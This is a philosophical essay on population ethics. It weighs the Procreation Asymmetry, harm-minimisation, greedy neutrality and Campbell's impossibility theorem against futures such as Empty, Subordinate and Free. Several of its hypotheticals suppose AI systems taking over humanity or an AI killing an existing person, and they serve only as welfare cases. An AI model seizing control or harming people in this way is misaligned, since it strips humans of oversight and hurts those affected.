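The reply also doesn't help the harm-minimisation view, which is about what we ought to choose and doesn't have to rank outcomes. Between Empty and Modest, either choice is permissible because neither involves harm. Between Modest and Mixed, we ought to choose Mixed, which involves 6 units of harm compared with 14 for Modest. Between Empty and Mixed, as before, we ought to choose Empty. Mogensen's argument would rule out this pattern if these were claims about which outcome is better, but Thomas accepts that what we ought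 to choose can be cyclical. The view therefore still requires us to choose extinction over a future with one miserable person in it.

Even as a claim about outcomes, the reply has a limit. Suppose that in a worse version of Mixed, A has 8 but B and C both have −5, so the total for the new people is −2. If we trade off welfare by adding it up, any future in which all three have lives worth living is better than this one, because its total is positive. The reply therefore has no equivalent of Modest to use as an intermediate step.

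We can prove the opposite. A future in which A, B and C each have −0.5 is worse than Empty, because it adds only bad lives. But it is better than the future with 8, −5 and −5, because the new people have a higher total (−1.5 rather than −2) and share it equally. So Empty is better than the future with 8, −5 and −5. Captive is simpler. It has no good new lives that could cancel the bad ones, so the Asymmetry directly ranks it below Empty.

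The reply still applies to futures far worse than the ones Holtug and Beckstead had in mind. Suppose that in every group of five new people, two live at 8 and three live at −5. The group's total is 16 − 15 = 1, which beats a future where all five have 0.1. If we add up welfare, a future in which most people are miserable isn't worse than Empty. Mogensen mentions the proviso that there shouldn't be "too many" bad lives, but on these numbers most lives can be bad without there being too many. Anyone drawn to the Asymmetry out of concern for people with miserable lives may find this too lenient, and would have to give misery extra weight to avoid it.

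### What greedy neutrality costs

Added lives can cancel good things as well as bad ones. Mogensen shows this in his 2023 paper with the outcomes (5, Ω), (6, 1) and (5, 5), where Ω means the second person never exists. By neutrality, (5, 5) isn't better than (5, Ω). But (5, 5) is better than (6, 1), since it has the same people, a higher total and perfect equality. So (6, 1) can't be better than (5, Ω), even though the existing person gains a point and the new person has a life worth living.

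This makes it hard to rank even a wholly happy future above an empty one. Suppose the existing person enjoys having successors, so that she has 11 in Free and only 10 in Empty. Nobody in this version of Free has a complaint, and the only person who exists in both futures is better off in it. But a future where she has 10 and A, B and C have 12 each would be better than this version of Free, since she loses 1 point and the others gain 4 each. That future only adds good lives to Empty, so it isn't better than Empty, and this version of Free can't be better than Empty either. Mogensen thinks greedy neutrality could also cancel whatever other values support human survival.

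Greedy neutrality does let defenders of the Asymmetry avoid saying that voluntary extinction would be better. In Beckstead's case of Voluntary Extinction, everybody agrees to have no children, which makes them all slightly better off. Suppose the existing person has 11 in Empty and 10 in Free. If we could ignore the new lives, Empty would be better. But Empty isn't better than a future where she has 11 and A, B and C have 1 each, and Free is better than that future. So this version of Empty isn't better than Free. Beckstead wanted to say that it is worse, and defenders of the Asymmetry still can't say so because of the happiness that would be lost. They can say only that the two are incommensurate, which is roughly what Roberts calls restricted neutrality, except that she treats them as equally good.

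In the same way, a loss to someone who already exists can fail to make a future worse than Empty. Suppose an AI system kills the existing person early, so that her welfare is 4 instead of 10, and then raises A, B and C to live at 8. This future is better than one in which she has 10 and they have 1 each, because total welfare is 28 instead of 13 and is more evenly spread. Empty isn't better than the future with a total of 13, so it isn't better than the one with the killing either. This doesn't make the killing permissible, since an act can be wrong even if its outcome is no worse. But under a theory that began with concern for victims, the outcome with a victim can no longer count as worse.

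Broome considers this kind of result absurd. He points out that global warming will kill tens of millions of people and will also raise or lower the world's population. That change will probably be large because it will persist through later generations. If neutrality is greedy, it will probably cancel the badness of the deaths, and we would have to conclude that global warming isn't bad overall. Taxes, education and social security also affect population, so greedy neutrality would cancel the good and bad effects of most policies in the same way.

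The intuition of neutrality was useful because it let us ignore these effects on population. Broome notes that when economists put a value on road safety, they routinely leave out the descendants of the people whose lives are saved. If neutrality is greedy, economists aren't entitled to leave those descendants out.

### Which principle should go?

Broome keeps the decomposition principle and gives up neutrality. With only one neutral level, adding a person almost always makes the world better or worse, and whether Mixed ranks above Empty depends on where that level lies. He allows that neutrality might survive as a claim about responsibility. On that view, a couple could make the world better by having a child and still do nothing wrong by not having one.

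Rabinowicz (2009), in *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality*, disagrees and thinks the objection confuses two meanings of "neutral". If a neutral change is one that leaves the value of the world exactly as it was, then adding it to a bad change should give a bad result. But Broome's original definition required only that a neutral change make the world neither better nor worse. An additional person can meet that definition and still change the value of the world, since the new outcome is incommensurate with the old one. There is no reason to expect such a change to leave the overall result unaffected.

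That seems right as a matter of logic. The decomposition principle gets much of its appeal from the picture of adding zero, and defenders of neutrality have good reason to reject that picture. But rejecting it doesn't make the conclusions about killing easier to accept. In one of Rabinowicz's examples, two people's welfare falls from 30 and 40 to 3 each, while a hundred new people come to exist at 3. He admits that the argument for calling these outcomes incommensurate is less compelling, because each newcomer gains little compared with what the two original people lose.

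Rabinowicz replies that Broome's own theory is no better off, because Broome thinks the neutral level is vague. Suppose it could be anywhere from 1 to 3. At 1, the two original people score 68 and the larger population scores 204. At 3, the scores are 64 and 0. So it would be indeterminate whether the terrible loss to the original people makes things worse. Rabinowicz asks whether this is any more credible than incommensurateness, and it is hard to see why it would be. But this is a problem for both theories, and total utilitarians, or anyone else who fixes the neutral level precisely, avoid it.

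Broome also complained that the appeal to incommensurateness was a fudge. Sartre's student faced a clash between different values, whereas two futures that differ by one person seem to involve more or less of the same value. Rabinowicz replies that, in general, one thing is better than another if we are required to prefer it, and that sometimes we are permitted to prefer either. On this account, we may prefer Free to Empty or Empty to Free.

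Jacob Nebel's *Asymmetries in the Value of Existence* (2019) locates the incommensurateness within each person's own interests. Living at −5 is worse for C than never existing, but for A, living at 8 is neither better nor worse than never existing, nor equally good. Nebel, too, denies that this leads to unacceptable conclusions about having children, and according to Mogensen he rejects the decomposition principle on different grounds. But Thornley's *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates* includes implausibly greedy neutrality among its objections to views with a range of neutral levels.

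Frick rejected the decomposition principle in 2017, but by 2022 he had a different proposal, which Mogensen describes, on which the ranking of two outcomes can depend on which others are available. Take (5, Ω), (5, 1) and (4, 4) again. If only (5, Ω) and (4, 4) are available, (5, Ω) is better. If only (5, 1) and (4, 4) are available, (4, 4) is better. If only (5, Ω) and (5, 1) are available, (5, 1) isn't worse. But if all three are available, (5, 1) is worse than (5, Ω), because choosing it would be unjust to the new person, who could have had 4. The verdicts on separate pairs can't be combined, so neutrality doesn't have to be greedy. Roberts also lets the ranking depend on which futures are available.

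Mogensen objects that these outcomes might arise naturally, without anybody choosing between them. It would be odd if (4, 4) were worse than (5, Ω) only when somebody had a say. Frick says (4, 4) is worse because everyone in it is worse off than everyone in (5, Ω), and that is true whether or not anybody chooses.

Frick's proposal would also undo Mogensen's defence of Mixed, which relied on comparing Empty with Modest and Modest with Mixed, then combining the results. If Mixed is available, choosing Modest would be unjust to A and B, who could have had 8, so we could no longer assume that Empty isn't better than Modest. If Modest isn't available, it has no bearing on the choice between Empty and Mixed. Defenders of the Asymmetry who escape greedy neutrality this way would need another reason to deny that C's misery makes Mixed worse than Empty.

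## What if the people are oppressed but their lives are still worth living?

In Subordinate, A, B and C have lives worth living, at 2 each. If they have a complaint, it's that they have no say in anything important and could have had 8 in Free. Victim-based theories can count that 6-point loss as harm, but only if Free was an available option. Whether Subordinate ranks below Empty on these theories therefore depends on what else humanity could have done.

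### How a better option can rule out a future

When Empty and Subordinate are the only options, the harm-minimisation view allows either. The existing person is at 10 in both, and also in Free. When Free is added as a third option, A, B and C could each have had 8 instead of 2, so Subordinate contains 6 + 6 + 6 = 18 units of harm, while Empty and Free contain none. The view now forbids Subordinate and still allows Empty, although the lives in Subordinate are the same as before.

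That isn't absurd in itself. If we can give a child a life at welfare level 8 or level 2, and the better life makes nobody else worse off, we shouldn't choose level 2. The option of having no child at all doesn't excuse that choice.

It causes trouble when choices come one after another, though. Suppose a government gives up the chance of Free because it expects the present generation to have no children. That amounts to choosing Empty, which contains no harm. Some years later, people decide to have children after all. Free is now out of reach, so A can't have more than 2, and the government is permitted to choose Subordinate. In two permissible steps it has reached the future that the view forbade at the start. Thomas sets aside sequences of choices, but anyone whose verdicts depend on the available options needs to explain what happens when the person choosing is the one who removed the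 other options.

### Ross's case

The harm-minimisation view gives a much worse result when Free requires sacrifices. Suppose humans can keep control of AI systems only by fighting a long war against them, which would ruin the present generation. If the present generation lets the AI systems take over, its members' lives go slightly better than in Empty, because they enjoy having successors.

| Future | Existing person | A | B | C | Total harm |
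|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 10 | Ω | Ω | Ω | 2 |
| Subordinate | 12 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 18 |
| Free | −20 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 32 |

The existing person could have had a welfare of 12, so she suffers 2 units of harm in Empty and 32 in Free. A, B and C together suffer 18 units in Subordinate. Empty contains the least harm, so we ought to choose it, even though the existing person would be better off in Subordinate and A, B and C would have lives worth living there.

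Free contains the most harm of the three, so nobody applying the view would choose it. But if we remove Free, the only harm left is the existing person's loss of 2 in Empty, so we have to choose Subordinate. Adding an option we ought to reject anyway switches the verdict from Subordinate to Empty.

This case is modelled on one that Ross (2015) devised in *Rethinking the person-affecting principle* while discussing Larry Temkin's view that one outcome can be better than another only if somebody fares better in it. In Campbell's version, Anne can live alone with a welfare of 1, Anne and Bob can both live at 10, or Anne can live at −2,000 and Bob at 1,000. The harms are 9, 990 and 2,010 respectively. The harm-minimisation view therefore requires us to leave Anne alone at 1, even though she could have had 10 and Bob could have had a good life too.

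Bob's life at 10 is what Ross called an improvable life, one that could have gone better for the same person under another available option. The problem of improvable life avoidance is that, on this view, we should avoid creating Bob because his good life could have been better. The philosopher Abelard Podgorski thinks a theory should never imply this. If we may create someone with a happy life, adding an option in which she is happier shouldn't generate a complaint that stops us from creating her at all.

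Horton calls the problem here a "backfiring objection". Suppose A objects to Subordinate because she could have had 8 in Free. Choosing Free would mean the existing person loses 32 points while A, B and C gain only 18 in total, so we won't choose it. The only other way to satisfy A's objection is to choose Empty, where she never lives, so anyone speaking for A should withdraw the objection. I think this diagnosis is right, and it suggests that an objection to one future should count only if we could defend choosing the alternative it appeals to.

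### Which objections are reasonable?

*Harms and objections* (McDermott 2019) treats improvable life avoidance as a more serious problem for harm minimisation than the familiar complaint about what it implies about different possible people. To solve this problem, McDermott revises the theory so that an objection counts only if the alternative it appeals to contains less total harm.

In the costly version of the three futures, A, B and C would each do better in Free. But Free contains 32 units of harm and Subordinate only 18, so their objection to Subordinate fails and it is permissible. The existing person can object to Free, because Empty is better for her and contains only 2 units. She can't object to Empty, because Subordinate, though better for her, contains more harm. McDermott's theory therefore allows both Empty and Subordinate. Thomas thinks a theory is wrong to allow the equivalent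 of Empty here, though allowing it is less implausible than requiring it.

Horton's conditions give a firmer answer. They also require that the alternative contain more total welfare and that no one can reasonably object to it. Total welfare is 10 in Empty, 18 in Subordinate and 4 in Free. A can't object to Subordinate, because Free has a lower total. The existing person can object to Empty, because Subordinate gives her 12 instead of 10 and has a higher total, and no one can reasonably object to it. She can object to Free for the same reasons. So we have to choose Subordinate.

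The exact wording of these conditions matters, as Thornley found in *The Procreation Asymmetry, Improvable-Life Avoidance, and Impairable-Life Acceptance*. On one natural reading, the condition about total welfare overall compares the two options only by the welfare of the people who exist in the alternative. The only person in Empty is the existing person, who has 10 either way, so Empty doesn't come out ahead and the captives can't object to Captive, however miserable they are. Horton told Thornley that he meant to compare the total welfare of everybody in the alternative with that of everybody in the option under objection. That gives 10 for Empty against −5 for Captive, so the captives can object.

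Even on that reading, Horton's theory doesn't always protect improvable lives. In one of Thornley's cases, we can create Amy alone at 1, Amy and Bobby at 49 each, or Bobby alone at 100. Bobby can object to the option with both of them, since he could have had 100 and the total would have been 100 instead of 98. Amy's objection to living alone at 1 then fails, because it appeals to an option that Bobby can reasonably reject. So on Horton's theory, we may create Amy at 1 but not both people at 49.

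Horton defended a milder version of this verdict, in which Amy and Bobby would have only 1 each. He compared it with a choice between creating nobody, Amy at 1, or Amy at 100. In that choice, creating nobody is permissible and creating Amy at 1 is wrong, even though it is worse for no one than creating nobody. Thornley answers that Horton's example refutes a general principle about options that are worse for no one but doesn't affect his own case. He seems right, because Amy at 49 has a far better life than Amy at 1, and Bobby's life is just as good as hers.

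### Comparing futures two at a time

Podgorski and Thomas start from choices between two options and then combine the results. On Podgorski's theory, people have complaints against one option relative to another, and if an option creates a person with a good life, that person "answers" some of the complaints against it. The option with less total unanswered complaint against it defeats the other. In the costly version, Subordinate defeats Empty, because the existing person has a complaint of 2 against Empty and nobody has one against Subordinate. Subordinate also defeats Free, because the unanswered complaints total 18 against Subordinate and 32 against Free. An option is impermissible if a second option defeats it and also defeats everything the first option defeats, so Subordinate is the only permissible future.

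Thornley found a case where this goes wrong. Amy can live alone at 100, or Amy can have 0 and Bobby 2. If these are the only options, we have to leave Amy at 100, since her complaint of 100 far outweighs Bobby's answer of 2. Now add a third option, creating Bobby alone at 1. The second option defeats the third, because Bobby is better off at 2 than at 1. The first option doesn't defeat the third, because Bobby doesn't exist in the first and so can't be compared. The first option therefore no longer defeats everything the second defeats, which makes the second permissible. Thornley suggests imagining Amy's life at 0 as her wonderful life with enough torture added at the end. It is hard to see how the chance to give Bobby a slightly worse life could justify that.

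Thomas borrows from the theory of voting, where majorities can prefer x to y, y to z, and z to x. A Condorcet winner is an option that beats each of the others when only those two are compared, and Thomas holds that we ought to choose it if there is one. Subordinate is the Condorcet winner in the costly version. For cases without a winner, he adapts Markus Schulze's "beatpath" voting rule. Option x is beatpath-better than option y if a chain of reasons leads from y to x, and every chain leading from x back to y contains a link weaker than any in the first chain.

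In Thomas's cycle, we have a reason to move from Adam alone at 100 to everyone at 105, then to an unequal option (95 for Adam, 125 each for the others), and then back to Adam alone. If we measure the strength of a reason by the difference in total harm, the reasons for these three steps have strengths of 5, 30 and 5. The unequal option is beatpath-better than everyone at 105, because the two reasons leading back through Adam alone each have a strength of only 5. The other two comparisons are ties, so we may choose either the unequal option or Adam alone.

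The rule also handles the version in which Free requires no sacrifice. A reason of strength 18 leads from Subordinate to Free and no reason leads back, so Subordinate is impermissible, while Empty remains permissible.

### An impossibility theorem

These repairs all deal with the costly version of Subordinate better than harm minimisation does. Campbell, in the 2026 working paper, which he wrote with Patrick Kaczmarek, argues that no repair of this kind can succeed in general. The target is any theory that accepts a principle called Harmless Permission: if an option results in no comparative or existential harm to anybody, it is permissible. (The principle leaves aside choices between different possible people, as well as lying, stealing, special obligations and anything else unrelated to the number, identity and welfare of people.)

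The argument uses the sadistic dominance case. Ella exists whatever we do, and Fred exists only in some options.

| Option | Ella | Fred |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | −9 | Ω |
| Shared | 1 | 1 |
| Sacrifice | −10 | 1,000 |

We could think of Ella as the last generation after some disaster and Fred as everyone who might come after it. Alone is then a future in which the last generation is miserable and no one follows it. Shared looks clearly better than Alone, because Ella's life goes from wretched to worth living and Fred also has a good life.

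McDermott's and Horton's theories both allow Alone, and McDermott's allows nothing else. On McDermott's theory, Ella can't object to Alone, because Shared contains 999 units of harm to Fred and Alone contains only 10 to her. Fred can object to Shared, because Sacrifice is better for him and contains only 11 units of harm. Ella can object to Sacrifice, because Alone is better for her and contains 10. On Horton's theory, Fred can object to Shared by appealing to Sacrifice, and this blocks Ella's objection to Alone in the same way that Bobby's objection blocked Amy's.

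Campbell draws four principles from cases like this one.

- **Non-Sadistic Dominance Addition.** Suppose everyone in one option has a life below zero. In another option, all of them are better off, some additional people exist, and everyone has an equally good life above zero. Then the option with the bad lives is impermissible.
- **Less-Improvable Life Acceptance.** We don't have to make a person even worse off in order to avoid a smaller harm to that same person. More exactly, if an option harms at most one person, and we weren't required to choose an alternative that is worse for her when those were the only two options, adding further options doesn't make that alternative required.
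- **Limit Permissible Harm.** An option is impermissible if it harms vastly more people than the alternatives do, and harms each of them vastly more.
- **No Dilemmas.** At least one of the available options is permissible.

(The working paper prints one clause of Less-Improvable Life Acceptance the wrong way round, with the alternative better for the person, but the proof needs it to be worse for her.)

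We can prove that these four principles conflict with Harmless Permission by replacing Fred with a large group of people, each of whom would have 1 in Shared and 1,000 in Sacrifice.

1. If Alone and Sacrifice are the only options, Alone harms nobody, since Ella would be worse off in Sacrifice. By Harmless Permission, Alone is permissible, so we don't have to choose Sacrifice.
2. Add Shared. By Less-Improvable Life Acceptance, we still don't have to choose Sacrifice.
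3. By No Dilemmas, something is permissible. If Sacrifice were the only permissible option, we would have to choose it, so either Alone or Shared is permissible.
4. Alone isn't permissible, by Non-Sadistic Dominance Addition.
5. Shared isn't permissible either, by Limit Permissible Harm, if the group is large enough and its members stand to gain enough from Sacrifice. This contradicts step 3.

Step 5 needs a stronger principle than the one in the paper. As printed, Limit Permissible Harm requires only that each set of options has some threshold for the number of people and some for the size of the harm. That is trivially true, because the thresholds can be higher than any number in the set. The proof needs thresholds that stay fixed while the group grows and its potential gains increase. This stronger principle is plausible when Ella's position stays the same, as it does here, so the flaw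 looks fixable.

Each theory gives something up to avoid the contradiction. The table applies the rules above to the case with the large group. For the beatpath rule, the strength of a reason is again the difference in total harm.

| Theory | Permissible options | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Harm-minimisation view | Alone | Non-Sadistic Dominance Addition |
| McDermott's revised theory | Alone | Non-Sadistic Dominance Addition |
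| Horton's theory | Alone, Sacrifice | Non-Sadistic Dominance Addition |
| Podgorski's theory | Shared, Sacrifice | Limit Permissible Harm |
| Beatpath rule | Sacrifice | Less-Improvable Life Acceptance |
| Total view | Sacrifice | Harmless Permission |

### What could a defender give up?

Campbell thinks the least promising response is to call the case a moral dilemma. In a real dilemma, neither side should seem to win, but here the reason against Alone seems strongest. Allowing Alone is nearly as unpromising a response. Critical-level utilitarians already accept something similar, but their view implies what Gustaf Arrhenius called the Sadistic Conclusion, that it can be better to create tormented lives than a larger number of lives worth living.

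A defender could instead accept that Shared makes Sacrifice obligatory. Campbell considers one rationale, which distinguishes reasons that can require us to act from reasons that can only permit us to. We have a requiring reason to avoid harming Ella in Alone and a slightly stronger one to avoid harming her in Sacrifice. But Sacrifice also creates many happy people, which gives us a permitting reason that might cancel the objection to Sacrifice, while the objection to Alone would remain.

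Campbell's reply gives another example. Georgia can have 100 points alone, 101 alongside Hank at −1,000, or 100 alongside Irving at 1,000. She has 1 point less than she could have both when she is alone and when Irving exists. If Irving's happiness cancels that harm and nothing cancels it when she is alone, we have to create Irving, which contradicts the Asymmetry.

That defeats this rationale, but the beatpath rule reaches Sacrifice by another route. It moves from Alone to Shared for Ella's sake, then from Shared to Sacrifice for the sake of the large group, and Ella's single point is too weak to lead back to Alone. The same rule doesn't require us to create Irving in Georgia's case, since there is no reason to move between having him and having nobody. So a defender can reject Less-Improvable Life Acceptance without giving up the Asymmetry. But this is still strange to tell Ella, who has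 to live at −10 because an option that would have given her 1 was available.

Campbell thinks abandoning Limit Permissible Harm is the least bad option, though it still has serious drawbacks. Someone who abandons it could hold that preventing harm to people who exist whatever we do always takes priority over improving the good lives of people whose existence depends on our choice. Shared would then be obligatory, however many people missed out on 1,000. According to Campbell, Michael Otsuka has suggested a view like this.

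Giving existing people absolute priority has an alarming consequence for futures like Subordinate. In Campbell's example, Josie can have a welfare of 100 alone, 101 alongside any number of people at 1, or 99 alongside the same people at 99. Absolute priority for Josie requires the option with 101. In the AI case, the present generation would have to leave its descendants under machines that keep their welfare barely above zero, rather than at 99, to gain 2 points for itself. Podgorski's theory permits this choice but doesn't require it.

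Campbell thinks the argument doesn't depend on Harmless Permission alone, because any principle that respects the Asymmetry seems to imply that we needn't make a miserable person worse off to create happy people, which is enough to start the proof. Campbell's 2024 version, which used three principles instead of four, also covered Podgorski's and Thomas's theories. The total view avoids the argument by requiring Sacrifice even when Alone is the only alternative, which many people will find as hard to accept as anything in the table.

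The theorem doesn't challenge the ranking of Captive below Empty, since the total view also ranks Captive lower. But it gives reason to doubt that a complete theory of harm could settle the harder cases, including Subordinate, without unwelcome implications in other cases.

### If Free would hold different people

So far, A, B and C have been the same people in Subordinate and in Free. The non-identity problem implies that after a few generations they almost certainly wouldn't be. Suppose Free would contain D, E and F instead. Then nobody created in Subordinate could have had a better life, so on the harm-minimisation view they no longer have a complaint.

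In the costly version, Subordinate now contains no harm, compared with 2 units in Empty and 32 in Free, so we have to choose Subordinate. This removes the awkward verdict in favour of Empty. But if the existing person has 10 in all three futures, we are now permitted to choose Subordinate over Free, even though nobody gains and three people have 2 when three others could have had 8. The only new people with a complaint would be those conceived before the two futures diverged.

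Philosophers disagree about whether this is acceptable. Parfit's No Difference View treats the choice between A at 2 and D at 8 the same as the choice between A at 2 and A at 8. McDermott thinks this view has less intuitive support than the Asymmetry, and that no complete theory seems to fit both. Thomas is undecided, and mentions an example from David Boonin in which it doesn't seem wrong to breed a horse with a life that is good for a horse when we could have created a human with higher welfare, though it would be wrong to give the human the horse's lower level. Otsuka argues in *How it makes a moral difference that one is worse off* that it matters morally whether a person is worse off than she herself could have been, siding with contractualists such as T. M. Scanlon against Parfit.

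One can believe this and still hold that it's wrong to create A at 2 when we could have created D at 8. Campbell calls the 6-point difference a "non-identity shortfall", and says the theories of Otsuka, Frick and Thomas, among others, can treat it as a separate source of wrongness. This again gives us a reason to choose Free over Subordinate. But simply adding the shortfall to the total harm brings back Ross's problem. In the costly version, Subordinate would again score 18 and Empty 2, and we would have to choose a world without people because different people could have had better lives.

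Pummer's *Future Suffering and the Non Identity Problem* defends the more limited principle that we can have a duty to bring about lives worth living that contain less suffering, rather than different lives worth living that contain more. This principle would favour Free if rule by AI systems meant pain or fear. It would give less support to Free if the people in Subordinate were comfortable and merely powerless.

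### Could they complain about power itself?

Someone who objects to Subordinate may not care much about the missing 6 points. They may think that A has a complaint because machines decide everything for her, and that she would have it even if no better life had been possible. If being ruled by machines makes A's life worse, her welfare level should already reflect that, since it measures how well her whole life goes. The interesting claim is that the machines wrong her in a way that goes beyond making her life worse.

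The theories above exclude this possibility from the start. Campbell sets aside everything except the number, identity and welfare of people. Thomas allows that rights might matter in other ways. He suspects that our reaction to letting a child starve comes partly from our power over the child, a factor he would rather keep out of his discussion.

The closest thing to such a complaint in this literature is Campbell's notion of intrinsic harm, which follows Elizabeth Harman and Seana Shiffrin. A person suffers intrinsic harm by being in a state with bad aspects, such as pain or bodily damage, whether or not she could have been better off or could have never existed. Campbell uses the idea to explain why Ella suffers harm in Alone even when the only alternative is Sacrifice. Subjection is different from pain and bodily damage, so it would take a further argument to count it as an intrinsic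 harm. But if it is one, A's complaint still holds both when Free isn't available and when Free would have held different people.

It's less clear that the complaint would put Subordinate below Empty. Every life contains some pain, so if intrinsic harm were enough to make creating someone wrong, creating the people in Free would be wrong too. A defender of ranking Subordinate below Empty would need to explain why subjection counts against creating a person when ordinary pain doesn't.

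Complaining about how others treat you is also different from complaining that you exist. A woman born into serfdom can condemn the lord who controls her life without wishing she had never been born. Bader doubts that there is a right against being created, because nobody would hold it until it was too late to respect. That doubt doesn't apply to a right against subjection, which A holds for as long as she lives and her rulers could start respecting tomorrow. Her complaint would give us a strong reason to prevent or end the machines' rule over her. But to use it to defend Empty, someone would have to argue that we wrong A by creating her, even though she is glad to be alive and we could have offered her nothing better.

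## Can it be permissible to continue humanity even if the empty future ranks higher?

So far, we have assumed that we know how well everyone's life would go in each future. But parents don't know whether a child will be happy, and a generation that continues humanity doesn't know whether its descendants will live in Free or in Captive. Some defenders of the Asymmetry think this uncertainty answers the extinction objection. They can accept that an empty future is better than one with a few miserable people, and still hold that we may choose the future with people, because each new person would have an excellent chance of a good life.

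### A gamble on one person's behalf

The harm-minimisation view, as defined earlier, doesn't cover uncertainty. The obvious extension is to choose the option with the least expected harm, multiplying each possible harm by its probability. In Thomas's example, we can create Eve, whose welfare will be 100 if a coin lands on heads or tails, but −1 if it lands on its edge. If the chance of an edge landing is one in a million, creating her has an expected harm of a millionth of a unit. Not creating her has none, so the rule forbids creating her, although her expected welfare is almost exactly 100.

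Any child might turn out to be miserable, so the rule would make it wrong to have children whenever only the children's interests are at stake. Thomas calls this a radical form of anti-natalism, the view that it is wrong to bring people into existence. He also considers McDermott's suggestion that we measure harm against the welfare the person could have expected under the alternative. This leads to the same conclusion, because −1 is still less than 0, which counts as Eve's expected welfare if we never create her.

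Thomas tentatively proposes the Expectational Asymmetry instead. It applies when we can either create nobody or create some new people without affecting anyone else. If the new people would all have bad lives in expectation, we ought not to create them. If they would all have good lives in expectation, we may create them but don't have to. So we may create Eve. Thomas leaves room for a more cautious version that gives extra weight to the ways a life could go badly.

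### From one gamble to a whole population

Anyone who accepts the gamble on Eve is under pressure to accept Mixed as well. The argument uses three principles. Statewise Supervenience holds that, in each way things could turn out, only the number of people in each position matters, not who they are. Personwise Supervenience holds that we should treat two choices alike if each person faces the same chances in both, even if one choice ties people's fortunes together and the other doesn't. Scale Invariance holds that replacing each person with the same number of clones makes no difference.

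In Mixed, A and B have 8 and C has −5. The argument then runs as follows.

1. By Statewise Supervenience, we should treat Mixed like a future in which a fair draw decides which of the three people has −5. However the draw comes out, two people have 8 and one has −5.
2. In that draw, each person has a two-thirds chance of 8 and a one-third chance of −5. By Personwise Supervenience, we should treat it like a single draw that gives all three of them 8 or all three of them −5, with the same chances.
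3. All three now share the same fortune, so by Scale Invariance we should treat this like creating one person with those chances.
4. Her expected welfare is (8 + 8 − 5) ÷ 3, or about 3.7. By the Expectational Asymmetry, we may create her, so we may choose Mixed over Empty.

The general result is the Group-Level Asymmetry. If the new people's lives would certainly be good on average, we may create them but don't have to. If they would certainly be bad on average, we ought not to.

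The argument also works in reverse. Minimising expected harm satisfies all three principles, so someone could keep the ban on Mixed by accepting the ban on creating Eve. Anyone who accepts the principles must accept both bans or reject both. Thomas thinks the ban on creating Eve is so implausible that we should reject both.

On his explanation, a good life can offset the harm of creating a bad one, but can't outweigh it. A's and B's happiness can therefore remove the objection to Mixed without giving us a reason to choose it. McMahan (2009), in *Asymmetries in the Morality of Causing People to Exist*, drew a similar distinction between the "reason-giving" and "canceling" functions of the good things in a life. Every life contains some suffering, so if the good things in a child's life couldn't cancel it, there would be an objection to having any child. If they also gave us a reason to have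 the child, the Asymmetry would be false. The Asymmetry therefore requires that the good things cancel the suffering without giving us a reason to have the child. McMahan found this ad hoc, because he could see no explanation for why they would have one function but not the other.

McMahan was describing good and bad things within one life, where the person who suffers also gets the benefits. But C gets nothing from A's happiness. Thomas's three principles are meant to connect the two cases by treating the distribution of good and bad lives in Mixed as though it were one person's set of chances.

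Thomas's "hard" and "soft" versions of the Asymmetry both permit Mixed if it does not reduce the existing person's welfare. Suppose it would reduce her welfare from 10 to 9. The objections to Mixed are then her loss of 1 and C's −5. On the soft version, A and B's combined welfare of 16 can offset both, so we may choose Mixed. On the hard version, it can offset only C's −5, so the existing person's loss remains and we have to choose Empty.

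The same three principles give some reason to doubt the hard version. Suppose Eve could either exist with 9 for certain, or have a one-third chance of existing with 10 and a two-thirds chance of never existing. Either choice seems permissible. But the principles require us to treat this like the choice between Adam alone at 10 and three people at 9, where the hard version requires us to choose Adam alone.

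### What this implies about extinction risk

Thomas ends by applying his theories to a choice about humanity's long-term future. He considers a great future with 10²⁰ flourishing lives, a drab future with as many lives that are barely worth living on average, and an extinct future with no lives. If we do nothing, we will probably get the great future, with small and equal chances of the other two. We could instead pay to replace the extinct future with a great one, or pay the same amount to replace the drab one.

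He assumes that both interventions have the same expected total welfare, and that the total view would favour either over doing nothing. He also assumes that the drab future would contain different people from the great one that could replace it, and that some people in the drab future would have bad lives. The expected misery in those lives is greater than the loss to people alive today.

He compares four theories, each combining the hard or soft version with a "narrow" or "wide" one. The wide theories accept Parfit's No Difference View about choices between different possible people, and the narrow ones reject it.

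| Theory | Do nothing | Prevent extinction | Improve the drab future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, soft | Wrong | Permissible | Permissible |
| Narrow, hard | Wrong | Wrong | Required |
| Wide, soft | Wrong | Permissible | Permissible |
| Wide, hard | Wrong | Wrong | Required |

None of the theories requires us to prevent extinction, and Thomas doubts that we could adjust the case so that any of them would. But all four forbid doing nothing. On the narrow, soft theory, doing nothing is wrong because we could have prevented the bad lives in the drab future, not because of the risk of extinction. If doing nothing and preventing extinction were the only options, the theory would permit either.

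The result therefore depends on the assumption about those lives. If everyone in the drab future had a life worth living, the narrow, soft theory would permit doing nothing, and the narrow, hard theory would require it. Thomas also describes a variant of the narrow, hard theory on which the good lives in each future offset the bad lives in that future. This variant requires us to do nothing, because the drab future's good lives make up for its bad ones. He tentatively rejects it.

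These verdicts concern what we ought to do. Thomas thinks total welfare is a leading contender as an account of which outcomes are better. On that account, Free and Mixed are both better than Empty, although we don't have to choose either. Roberts also separates what we ought to do from which outcomes are better, but takes the opposite view of the outcomes.

### The distant planet

In an unpublished paper, *Human Extinction and the Morality of Procreation*, McMahan imagines that we could populate a distant planet with a vast number of people. It is statistically certain that many would have good lives and far fewer would have bad ones. Roberts represents the good lives as +10 and the bad lives as −10. As in Holtug's argument, if the good lives count for nothing, we are required to leave the planet empty. McMahan concludes that the Asymmetry must be wrong about good lives. In *Thou Shalt Not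 Create; But If Thou Dost, Thou Shalt Kill?* (2024), he defends a weaker asymmetry, on which we have some reason to create well-off people but a stronger reason not to create equally badly-off ones.

Roberts agrees that it would be implausible to forbid the settlement, but she doesn't think the happy settlers' lives balance out the misery of the others. She writes that the settlement is permissible because of "what the choice looks like from the perspective of each additional possible person". For each one, a good life is much more likely than a bad one, so the gamble is worth taking.

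Roberts supports this with a case about your own child, who will exist whatever you do. If you do nothing, the child's lifetime welfare will be zero. You could instead do something that would very probably make the child's life much better but might leave it well below zero. Roberts thinks you may take the gamble, and that taking it is still permissible if it turns out badly. She thinks the same applies to each possible settler, except that we may also choose not to bring the settlers into existence, which isn't an option with your own child.

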